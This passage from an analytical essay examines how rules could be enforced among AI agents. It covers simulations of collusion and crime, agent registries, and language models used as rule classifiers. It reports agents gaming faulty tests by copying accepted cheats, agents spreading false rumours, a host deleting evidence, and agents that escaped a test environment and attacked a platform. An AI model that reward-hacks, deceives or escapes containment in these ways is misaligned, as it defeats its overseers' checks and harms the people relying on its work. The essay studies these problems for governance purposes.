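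The third version differed from the second in its penalties and also in its notices, which gave firms regular feedback and advised them to diversify. The notices may have helped by themselves. The program also looked for concentration and specialization, the same measures the researchers used to score collusion. A firm could therefore improve its score by making some of both products, even if it found another way to keep prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines accounted for part of that drop.

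A program enforced the rules, and neither firm had any role in punishing the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in effect relied on Becker's calculation, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty.

### Reporting crimes in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) gave agents a small part in enforcement. They put ten agents in a simulated town where they could work, talk and vote, but also punch or intimidate each other, steal, and set fire to buildings. The four studies totaled 79 runs, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before each study.

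The studies used CoordX, a system the researchers designed. It stores every action as a digitally signed entry in a shared record and can refuse an action before it takes effect. Signing the entries did not reduce crime, but refusing crimes in advance stopped all of them, including 124 attempts in the first two studies. In a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching.

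Other versions let the crimes happen and relied on victims and witnesses to report them. The simulation judged each report and automatically sanctioned the offender if it found the report proven. In the second study, agents had to go to a police station to report a crime. They reported only 54 of 527 crimes, and crime was no lower than in a town without enforcement. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. This suggests that even a small inconvenience can discourage these agents from helping to enforce a rule.

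The third study also compared two kinds of evidence. With the signed record, 92% of reports were proven, against 42% with witnesses. The researchers built in most of this gap by basing the chance that a witness's report would succeed on Australian crime statistics, while making the record always confirm a report of a real crime. The difference in crime is more informative. The town with the record had fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs, and 118 in total against 154. The agents in that town had also read that proof was certain, so the announcement may have mattered as much as the record.

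One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. After a sanction, the typical offender committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them. The other nine agents together committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 with witnesses, so better proof may have deterred agents that weren't seeking conflict.

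The sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that cared only about its score. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the average penalty was only about 69 points. The average penalty would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported more than 38% of intimidation with certain proof, or more than 78% with witness evidence. Anchor's persistence is therefore weak evidence that agents in general ignore sanctions. Every agent also ran on a Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier simulation with Grok had been especially violent.

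### A dishonest host

An honest simulation engine judged all the reports in the first three studies. In the fourth, the researchers divided the agents among three organizations, and the one that owned Anchor hosted the platform. In some runs they programmed this host to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against the other organizations' agents.

The study compared this central host with a shared record that each organization checked for itself. With the shared record, an action took effect only if every organization except the actor's own approved it, and a report succeeded only if every organization except the accused agent's own confirmed the crime.

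| | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Central host, honest** | 0 | None filed |
| **Central host, cheating** | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| **Shared record, everyone honest** | 0 | None filed |
| **Shared record, one organization cheating** | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints that agents made. These results follow almost entirely from the design, and the researchers treated them as checks that the simulation worked. The honest host prevented crime as well as the shared record did, so the record is useful mainly as protection against a dishonest host. The record could also create a new problem, because a rule that requires every other organization's approval lets a dishonest one block legitimate actions. The researchers didn't test this, and their agents had no way to attack CoordX.

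Agents from the two honest organizations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the crimes they suffered rose only from 11 to 21. The researchers had instead expected victims to stop filing useless complaints or to strike back. Nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents from the town.

Hadfield's argument that private enforcers keep a classifier honest hardly applied here. The host imposed the sanctions itself, so the agents had little help to withdraw, and they had no rival host to turn to. They could have voted to expel Anchor, but two simulated days may have been too short for them to organize.

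### Do agents punish at their own expense?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested voluntary punishment directly in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. They had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds of the 2006 game in which players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to reduce another member's total by three tokens or raise it by one.

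Llama-3.3-70B joined this group 99.6% of the time, while o1-mini joined 28%. The researchers concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more likely to free ride. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, joined every time on its medium setting.

Agents that joined weren't necessarily willing to punish. Human players in the original experiment punished about five times for every three rewards, whereas every language model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o joined 97.5% of the time but almost never punished, possibly because its groups had no serious free riders. If such agents had to enforce rules among traders, they might still praise the honest ones without ever boycotting one who cheated.

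Newer models without extended reasoning can be just as selfish. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. It told the models to maximize their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had given theirs no goal. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the models achieved only 7% of the possible gains.

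| Mechanism | Who makes cheating costly | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nobody | 7% |
| **Reputation, including past partners' histories** | Later partners | 23% |
| **Reputation, partner's own history only** | Later partners | 32% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | That partner | 59% |
| **Mediator that plays for those who delegate to it** | The game's software | 70% |
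| **Contract with automatic payments** | The game's software | 80% |

Reputation is the closest of these to a boycott, because players changed partners every round and could see how each new partner had treated other players. But this setup didn't test whether agents would make a sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the four games, a player who refuses to cooperate always earns one point more that round than by cooperating.

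The harder task was to distinguish players who had refused to help a cheat from players who were cheats themselves. Information about past partners should have made this easier, but the models did no better with it. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no history. No public body told them which refusals were justified. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the most successful models, cooperation became almost universal with repeated play, mediators and contracts.

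In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market closer to the oil trade. Each of 18 agents produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept another's goods and then fail to deliver its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 agents programmed to cheat. They tested eight arrangements, including these six:

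| Arrangement | Who acts against cheats | Average total earnings of honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediator that completes both sides of a trade** | A program, if both agents choose it | 1,556 |
| **Agents can drop and replace trading partners** | Agents | 1,352 |
| **Regulator with fines and suspensions** | A program | 1,288 |
| **Messages only** | Agents, informally | 1,209 |
| **Court with a filing fee** | Victims complain, a program punishes | 852 |
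| **Paid punishment** | Agents | 685 |

In the last arrangement, an agent could pay 1 to take 3 from anyone else. Ng and Shen attribute its failure to free riding. They think the court failed because victims didn't want to pay the fee or risk a fine for an invalid complaint. Free riding can't be the whole explanation. If agents had just declined to punish or complain, they should have earned about as much as agents with only messages, but they earned much less even in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added any cheats. The agents may have wasted money punishing each other. The difference could also be partly chance, because the researchers ran each arrangement only once.

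Dropping a trading partner worked much better than paying to punish one. Each agent started with seven to nine partners, so it could usually do without a cheat while it looked for a replacement. Dropping the cheat also protected the agent, just as rejecting spam protects a mail server. The simulation calculated reputation scores and showed them to the agents, so they didn't have to work out who the cheats were.

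None of these experiments tests the main claim of Hadfield and Weingast's model. In some, a program punishes agents. In others, agents can punish each other, but no public body decides which acts deserve punishment. *Altared Environments* had a public rule but rewarded its agents for enforcing it. A better test would be to publish a ruling against a trader and check whether agents that the trader had never cheated would give up profitable deals with that trader.

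### How an accepted cheat spreads

Public information can also undermine a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Most agents had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test and required them to report a task they couldn't complete.

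When OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each piece of code as accepted or rejected. Although all the agents had the same written rule, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Nobody in the team could punish anyone. The automatic check had become a second classifier that contradicted the written rule, and most agents followed the check. Similarly, the learner in Sarkar and colleagues' study ignored a chieftain's order when the villagers did something else. The record also gave Vaid's agents a working method, which may be why many copied cheats that the check had rejected.

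Later corrections only partly worked. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when nobody had ruled on the cheat, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated when the check had already accepted it.

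Vaid therefore recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The model's training also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. So a written rule may be enough for some models, at least on this kind of task.

### Prevention and its limits

Prevention worked better than punishment in both the simulated town and the marketplace. It doesn't need anyone to report an offence or pay to punish it, and it works on an agent like Anchor that punishment doesn't deter. But a program can block an act only if it can recognize the act as wrongful when it is attempted. CoordX could block every punch because punching was a separate command, but it couldn't tell whether a permitted message was a lie. In the oil town, a tap that always pours a full brass pint would prevent short measure, but it wouldn't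 stop the trader from spreading false rumours about a rival.

Ng and Shen's most effective attackers, which ran on a language model, exploited this weakness. They mentioned a real trade and then claimed that the other party was saving its best deals for somebody else. Agents could check that the trade had happened but not what the parties had intended. The attackers also made tempting offers that they didn't honour. Together these tactics cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, even though the mediator still protected every trade that both sides entrusted to it.

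Other acts are wrongful only as part of a pattern. A firm may make only one product because it is good at making it, and market division becomes visible only over several rounds. A program that blocked such decisions in advance would also block ordinary specialization. The regulator in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study had to wait for evidence and then impose a penalty. It used fixed thresholds, so a firm might learn to stay just below them.

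Prevention also needs a classifier, since somebody has to decide what to block. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed four of the 39 actions available to their agents and didn't measure whether honest agents lost anything useful. The choice was easy because all four were crimes. In harder cases, a mistaken block could stop an agent from doing something justified, such as breaking a rule in an emergency. Under deterrence, the agent could act and defend itself afterwards, as a litigant in Athens could.

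Deterrence requires a penalty that matters to someone. A fine may not change the behavior of an agent instructed to seek conflict, but it could persuade the agent's owner to change the instructions, if the victims can find out who the owner is. A boycott can work even without the owner's cooperation, because an agent can't cheat the others again if they all refuse to trade with it, whether or not the threat of punishment deters it.

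## Proposed registries and rule-setting bodies for AI agents

Traders can refuse to deal with a cheat only if they can recognize him. Everyone in the oil town knew the trader by sight, but the owner of an AI agent can delete it and start an identical one under another name. Customers who are boycotting the old agent may then buy from the new one without realizing it.

### Cheap identities

Suppose an AI agent sells oil to Ruth and Omar on the same terms as the human trader. Cheating one of them saves 35, but losing both customers for a month costs 45 in present value, so a joint boycott deters cheating. If the agent can return under a new name for 5, cheating becomes profitable. The town could restore the loss of 45 by making every new seller wait a month before trading, but honest newcomers would have to wait too.

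*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "identity shedding", in which an agent takes a new name to escape the reputation and debts attached to its old one, while keeping its skills and money. The paper proposes credentials that can't be transferred to another agent. This would stop a cheat from buying an honest agent's name, but the registry would also have to stop the cheat from applying for a new one.

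Most agents own nothing, so when others refuse to deal with one, the loss falls on its owner. An owner with a thousand agents will hardly notice losing one. The penalty therefore has to extend to the owner's other agents, and even then it achieves little if the owner is a company with no assets.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in an article based on a workshop of 25 specialists, ask for ID systems that can track agents as people copy, modify or merge them. If one of two identical copies cheats, customers have good reason to avoid both, since the other would probably cheat in the same situation. They have less reason to avoid a copy that its owner has since retrained.

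### Registration as an off-switch

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a public register for AI agents, similar to the one for companies. A company has to register an address and name somebody to receive legal papers, so a customer can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, just as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Cancelling the registration, which Hadfield calls a form of "off-switch", would then quickly destroy most of the agent's economic value.

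Under this proposal, the state gives customers a reason to avoid deregistered agents by fining those who buy from them. Suppose Omar gains 20 from such a purchase, and the authorities discover one in fifty. The fine would have to exceed 1,000 to deter him, though automatic transaction records could make discovery much more likely. Icelandic law similarly made it an offence to help a full outlaw.

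US senator Mark Warner's (2026) draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* proposes a milder version for agents that act for consumers on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Companies offering such agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered companies, but the draft's section on refusals doesn't require them to. The FTC would deregister companies rather than individual agents, which would make identity shedding harder but also cut off customers whose own agents did nothing wrong.

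Private registries could perform some of these functions without legislation. Hadfield thinks they can manage relations among their members but not between members and outsiders, such as someone whose property an agent damages.

A register also doesn't settle who pays for the damage an agent causes. Legislators could make the owner or the developer liable for everything an agent does. They could instead make the agent a legal person, able to own property and be sued, but it would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. Hadfield and colleagues warn that owners might use such agents to escape liability. In August 2026, Argentina's Congress was considering a form of legal personhood for agents, and Delaware had a similar proposal.

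### What an agent's ID should reveal

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates three things that people often combine under the word "ID". Identity binding links an agent to a person or company. Certification supports claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. An ID uniquely identifies one running instance of an agent and can carry the identity and certification information.

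The workshop article proposes giving an agent a pseudonym that works like a license plate. The agent's owner registers with a third party, which issues the pseudonym and can trace it to the owner after an incident. A separate profile lists the agent's components, its test results and what its owner has authorized it to do. A shop could ignore this information for a small sale and ask for more before a large money transfer.

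| | Hadfield | Chan and colleagues | Hadfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can find the responsible party** | Anyone, through a public register | Possibly only an intermediary or authorized parties | The registry, which can disclose it when necessary |
| **Must others check?** | Yes, by law | Platforms and trading partners decide | No |

Hadfield wrote the first proposal alone and co-wrote the other two, so the fact that all three see a need for IDs isn't independent support. The proposals differ mainly over how much should be compulsory. An optional check is easier to introduce, but a cheat can keep trading with anyone who skips it.

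The pseudonyms could also hinder a boycott. The article calls them "pairwise", which in existing identity systems usually means each trading partner sees a different identifier. If Ruth knew a dishonest agent by one identifier and Omar knew it by another, her warning would be useless to him unless the registry connected the two. The proposed profile has no standard entry for past offences. A registry could add one while keeping the owner's name secret, but somebody would have to decide which acts to record.

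### A body that answers agents' questions

A paper on AI and democracy published by the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes Model Specification Institutions (MSIs) to set rules for AI agents. An MSI would use citizens' assemblies, expert panels, juries or oversight boards. Democratic procedures would determine how its members are selected, as they do for judges and juries. AI developers would not choose the members.

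The members would write and update a document setting out what agents may and may not do. They would also produce datasets of examples, which developers could use to train agents or a second model that scores an agent's behaviour. If the document and examples don't settle a case, an agent could ask a live service for a ruling before acting.

In one of the paper's examples, a retailer's agent chooses among thousands of suppliers, and a local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop one of them. Suppose the retailers' trade association has set up an MSI whose document says that members' agents must not give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers.

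If the official objects that the supplier opposed their re-election, the document is probably enough, and the agent should ignore the message. If the official alleges unfair labour practices, the agent needs to check whether a court has confirmed them and whether the labour rules are themselves in dispute. If the supplier insulted a wealthy resident, dropping the supplier might uphold a norm of civility or give the rich special treatment. The agent could look for a similar case in the examples or ask the live service. The service would either ask a human jury or predict what one would say, and the MSI would keep checking its predictions against real juries.

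Juries could hear only a tiny share of the questions. Suppose 10,000 agents each make 500 decisions a day and refer one in a thousand to the MSI. That is 5,000 questions a day. A jury that spends 15 minutes on each can answer 32 in eight hours, so the MSI would need 157 juries sitting at once. Most answers would have to be a model's predictions, and their value would depend on how reliably the model can classify conduct.

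The live service would remove much of the burden that Hadfield and Weingast saw in asking the elders about every case. But other suppliers can't coordinate around a private answer. If the retailer's agent drops the supplier against the MSI's advice, they can punish the retailer only if they know about the ruling. Publishing the ruling could expose commercial plans, as Omar's question about the wedding feast would have exposed his plans.

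### The formal definition

The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper defines a system of enforced rules as a game in which each agent responds to what the others do. The classification C(s, a) is 1 if act a is wrongful in situation s and 0 otherwise. The sanctioning scheme σᵢ(s, a) gives the probability of each possible response by agent i to seeing the act. A set of strategies that carries out these sanctions is a C–σ equilibrium if no agent can do better on average by changing its own strategy alone.

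In the oil market, C is 1 when a customer has paid for a pint and the trader pours less. Omar's strategy σ is then to go without oil for the next month. With two buyers, these strategies can form an equilibrium, because a boycott costs the trader more than cheating saves, and Omar would lose his own protection by staying out of the boycott. However sensible the rules were, the same C and σ would not be an equilibrium in a town where nobody would notice his absence.

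The definition therefore tests whether an arrangement holds together but doesn't give a reason to punish. The paper acknowledges that what motivates punishment is still an open question.

A newly arrived agent doesn't know C or σ. It starts with beliefs about what they might be and updates those beliefs as it sees what others punish. The paper calls an agent ε-normatively competent if its average payoff is within ε of what an agent that already knew the rules would get. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, ε can't be zero. Clear public rules should make ε smaller.

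A competent agent may still cheat. Suppose an agent fills 1,000 orders and knows that nobody can check 30 of them. By cheating on those 30, it saves 1,050 and incurs no penalty. The paper measures this kind of misconduct with sanction regret, which counts the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those in the equilibrium and gives less weight to later ones. If agents in the equilibrium never cheat, this agent's sanction regret before discounting is 30, whereas a count of detected offences would be zero.

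### Should agents punish on their owners' behalf?

The paper argues that AI agents should refuse to deal with businesses that flout the law. People now sometimes refuse to trade with such businesses themselves. If they hand those choices to agents that consider only price and quality, businesses will have less reason to obey the law. Agents could also make it easier to punish these businesses, since an owner could set a policy once, as the owner of a mail server does with a blocklist.

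But the owner still bears any loss from the boycott. Warner's draft forbids a consumer's agent to manage purchases in a way that causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, and the user can't waive this protection. Avoiding a seller known to cheat protects the user, so it should be allowed. Passing up a safe bargain because the seller cheated a stranger is harder to justify, and a court might find that the agent had broken its duty. The sacrifice that Hadfield and Weingast's model requires could therefore conflict with a law meant to keep agents loyal.

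An agent also needs to know when evidence justifies a refusal. In another of the paper's examples, social media users might accuse a supplier of not paying its taxes, or a lower court might have found it guilty. If thousands of agents acted on the accusations alone, they could ruin an innocent business before any court heard the case. The paper also rejects agents that pressure trading partners over party politics, but communities disagree about what counts as political. Some would want an agent to avoid a supplier whose salesperson insults a racial group, while others would consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant.

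### Appointment and capture

In the retailer example, the trade association appoints the MSI, and the suppliers have no guaranteed place on it. They are in much the same position as senders on an email blocklist, who are harmed by being listed but can't choose another list. A city or state could require representative juries instead, but agents trade across borders. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's paper, each community needs a single classification scheme, and higher institutions can settle which group governs what. The paper doesn't identify a body that could settle this between two MSIs in different countries.

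Companies may also gain influence over the classifier that reviews them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study they cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, possibly because dishonest sites had the most to gain from buying a certificate.

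Warner's draft would let the FTC recognize independent bodies to certify agents, but not bodies that get most of their revenue from a single agent company or large platform. A certifier that earned a third of its revenue from each of three big companies would still qualify, although it would lose a third of its revenue if any of them left. A certificate would create only a presumption that the company is complying, and the FTC could override it.

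Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed that AI developers choose among competing private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes and license the regulators. Developers would have a reason to pick a lenient regulator, so the scheme would depend heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw licences.

Compulsory registration also weakens a safeguard that Hadfield emphasizes in her reply to Schauer. She argues that private enforcers keep a classifier to its own rules because they can stop helping it. If the law fines anyone who deals with a deregistered agent, enforcers can't stop without risking a fine, even when the registry starts excluding the government's critics. Voters and courts would then have to restrain the registry. Making registry checks optional would preserve the safeguard but make exclusion a weaker penalty.

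### How an excluded agent could appeal

Warner's draft gives the most detail on platforms that refuse an agent for failing their security or privacy standards. The platform must explain the refusal to the agent's provider and report it to the FTC, which would publish a version without sensitive information. The provider gets a provisional 14 days to fix the problem, and the platform can keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider can also appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the evidence didn't support it.

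This gives the provider a better chance of a hearing than many listed email senders get. But only the provider can appeal, even though the user may need the agent to pay a bill the next day. The draft also lets the FTC write its own procedure for cases where the FTC itself deregisters a provider. Chan and colleagues likewise leave open what recourse people should have when a certificate is wrong.

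Chaffer and colleagues propose online arbitration fast enough for disputes between agents, supported by other tribunals. A fast ruling would help an innocent agent only if everyone accepted it. This would be easier with a single public register, because one correction would reach everyone who checks it. When a Mastodon server is on several blocklists, its operator has to persuade the maintainers of each list separately.

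### What exists in late 2026

The new American state laws require AI developers and auditors, rather than agents, to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large AI developers must register with New York by January 2027 and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. California will require people who carry out certain AI audits to register starting in 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A companion law sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems.

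Warner introduced his bill in July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that it was before the Senate Commerce Committee. The firm points out that the bill has no rule for who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. Somebody who asks for "a good hotel in New York", for example, might get a much more expensive one than they expected.

Some payment companies have developed ways to identify trustworthy AI agents. American Banker's *Mastercard, Visa embrace agentic AI* reports that Visa has released a protocol for telling trusted agents from rogue ones. Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, gives agents a digital identity and a separate trust rating, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*.

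In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on a shared way to recognize agents. It would link each agent to a verified operator, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Each network would still decide which agents to accept. If the plan succeeds, a few companies could shut an agent out of much of online shopping, as browser makers can shut out a certificate authority. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, published a draft framework for payments by agents but left shared methods of identifying agents for possible later publications.

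Registration by itself achieves little. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents in early 2026, of which about 12% were active. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, found almost no active governance in the wider collection of software and services that includes Moltbook. A data breach also exposed 1.5 million of Moltbook agents' access tokens, and anyone with an agent's token could act in its name.

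Agents can also bypass registration checks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill has agents enter a platform through a separate interface but doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got in through security flaws, so requiring registration checks would not have stopped them.

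## Language models as the public classifier

A registry can show which company is behind an AI agent, but other agents still need to know whether something it did was wrong. Somebody could publish a language model and a rulebook, and anyone could then give the model the rulebook and an account of what an agent did. The model would label the act permitted or forbidden, and everyone who ran it on the same account would get the same label. That label would be the ruling, and the model would not punish anyone. The Model Specification Institutions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's paper would also answer agents' questions, but human juries would back their answers.

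### What cheap answers would change

Hadfield and Weingast object that a body answering questions one by one would run out of time and learn people's private plans. A published language model weakens both objections, because thousands of customers can run copies at once, and Omar can run one on his own computer without telling the elders about his wedding feast.

Customers could also find out how well the rules suit them before they support a boycott. Omar could estimate his convergence by entering fifty past deliveries that he considered wrongs and counting how many the classifier labels as forbidden. If it labels thirty as forbidden, his convergence is about 0.6, far above the 0.11 he needs to join.

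If anyone can look up a ruling in seconds, it also matters less whether people can work through the rules themselves. Customers can coordinate on the ruling even if none of them could have derived it.

They still have to agree on which model and rulebook to use, and they need the same account of what happened. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers all saw the delivery, whereas an AI agent may know only what other agents report. Omar also still gives up 20 when he boycotts, whatever the label is.

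Some questions have no obvious right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Supporters of asking language models expect answers that are cheaper, more consistent and closer to ordinary usage than a judge's intuition. Critics doubt that the models are reliable enough. For a boycott, an arbitrary answer may be better than none, because everyone then at least knows what to do. But people whom such answers often go against will have less reason to enforce them.

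### How one system works

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model close to the proposal. The model classifies messages for websites, such as posts about cheating in a video game, but the same steps could apply to the oil trade.

1. Somebody writes a policy in ordinary language, such as "A seller must deliver at least the quantity the customer paid for."
2. The user gives the model the policy and the material to classify.
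3. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies.
4. It gives a label, and the user decides what to do about it.

Older classifiers learn a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining them. gpt-oss-safeguard reads the written policy directly, so the user only has to edit the text. OpenAI first developed this approach for its own use, by rewarding a model for matching the judgments of human experts. Anyone can download and run gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes.

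OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than these models. Safety reasoning also took up to 16% of the computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

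*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, giving models 1,000 conversations, each with three rulebooks, and asking which rules the chatbot had broken. The simplest rulebooks contained about 16 independent rules. Others added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used invented concepts that couldn't have appeared in the models' training data. The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set of broken rules.

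| Rulebook | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent rules** | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| **Exceptions and conditions** | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| **Invented concepts** | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

These scores would be higher for a single dispute. If GPT-5.5's errors were independent across the 16 rules, finding the exact set 54% of the time would mean getting each rule right about 96% of the time. The oil customers need an answer about only one rule, but that rule would often have exceptions, and gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions only when the researchers picked out the relevant rules for it.

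A model may also have to work out which sentences in a rulebook are rules before applying them. *BMMS* (2026) used a panel of models to pick out sentences that bind an AI system and had a human expert check 60 of the decisions. The expert agreed with 94.4% of the panel's selections from AI developers' own specifications, but only 66.7% of those from conduct regulations. The expert would also have kept more than half of the sentences the panel rejected from developers' specifications, often because they described how the assistant behaves without sounding like rules.

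### Do people who ask the same question get the same answer?

Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Users can turn off most of this randomness, but small numerical differences between computers can still change an answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 legal questions to three models repeatedly. One model gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, another on 43.0% and the third on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, so the inconsistency may have come from cases that could reasonably go either way. A human court would also find those cases hard, but would announce a single result.

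Rewording the question causes more trouble. In one American case, a judge asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" to help decide whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes of this kind, wording the question about each in nine ways, such as whether the customer was covered, whether the customer was not covered, and whether the model agreed that the customer was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict for all nine wordings.

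Some of the wordings would also confuse people, such as asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. But even after dropping the four most troublesome wordings, the researchers found full agreement in only a third of cases. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond the basic stages, so current models are probably more consistent. GPT-4, the most consistent of the 15 models, gave the same verdict to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes.

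Even the order of the rules in a policy can affect a language model's verdicts. *LPG* (2026) shuffled the rules without changing any of them, and three small models gave the same verdicts as before only 80% to 89% of the time.

Switching models changes still more rulings. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models whether 5,000 chatbot responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, which implies that all three agreed on about 58%.

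One response gave a parent a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as requested. Claude judged the curriculum inaccurate because it omitted established theories, while o3 accepted it because everything in it was true. The researchers designed their questions to set one value against another, so models should disagree less often on everyday cases, although the disputes that reach a classifier are often difficult.

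Vague rules cause much of the disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five other models whether real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. Hardly any ruling under such a rule would be predictable enough to support a boycott.

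### Two agents and a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time

Suppose Ruth and Omar each have an AI agent that buys oil for them. The trader gives Ruth less oil than she paid for, which the rulebook forbids, and both agents use the classifier's label to decide whether to boycott the trader. Each query has a 5% chance of returning the wrong label. The agents could each query the classifier, or both rely on a single answer that the elders publish.

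| | Separate queries, independent errors | One published answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Both boycott** | 90.25% | 95% |
| **One boycotts alone** | 9.5% | 0% |
| **Neither boycotts** | 0.25% | 5% |

When agents query the classifier separately, the joint boycott fails 9.75% of the time, nearly twice the classifier's error rate. A boycott that needed ten agents would fail 40% of the time.

The two-buyer market would still deter the trader from cheating. Losing both customers for a month costs the trader 45, and a 5% chance of keeping each sale by mistake reduces the expected loss only to 42.75, which is more than the 35 that cheating saves. The greater danger is to Ruth's trust in Omar. If she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that he no longer supports the rules, and his agent then buys oil when hers boycotts, her estimate rises to 51%, because a wrong label and a loss of support for the rules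 are about equally likely explanations. A published answer would remove that doubt by showing her which label his agent had received.

In a larger market, separate errors can be an advantage. Suppose there are 1,000 customers, a boycott needs 900 of them, and the classifier misses a violation 5% of the time. If customers query it separately, about 950 will join and the boycott will almost never fail, whereas with one published answer it fails 5% of the time. The difference is more serious for an honest trader. If the classifier wrongly condemns honest acts at the same rate, the trader loses only about 50 customers for a month under separate queries, but has a 5% chance of losing all 1,000 under a single published answer.

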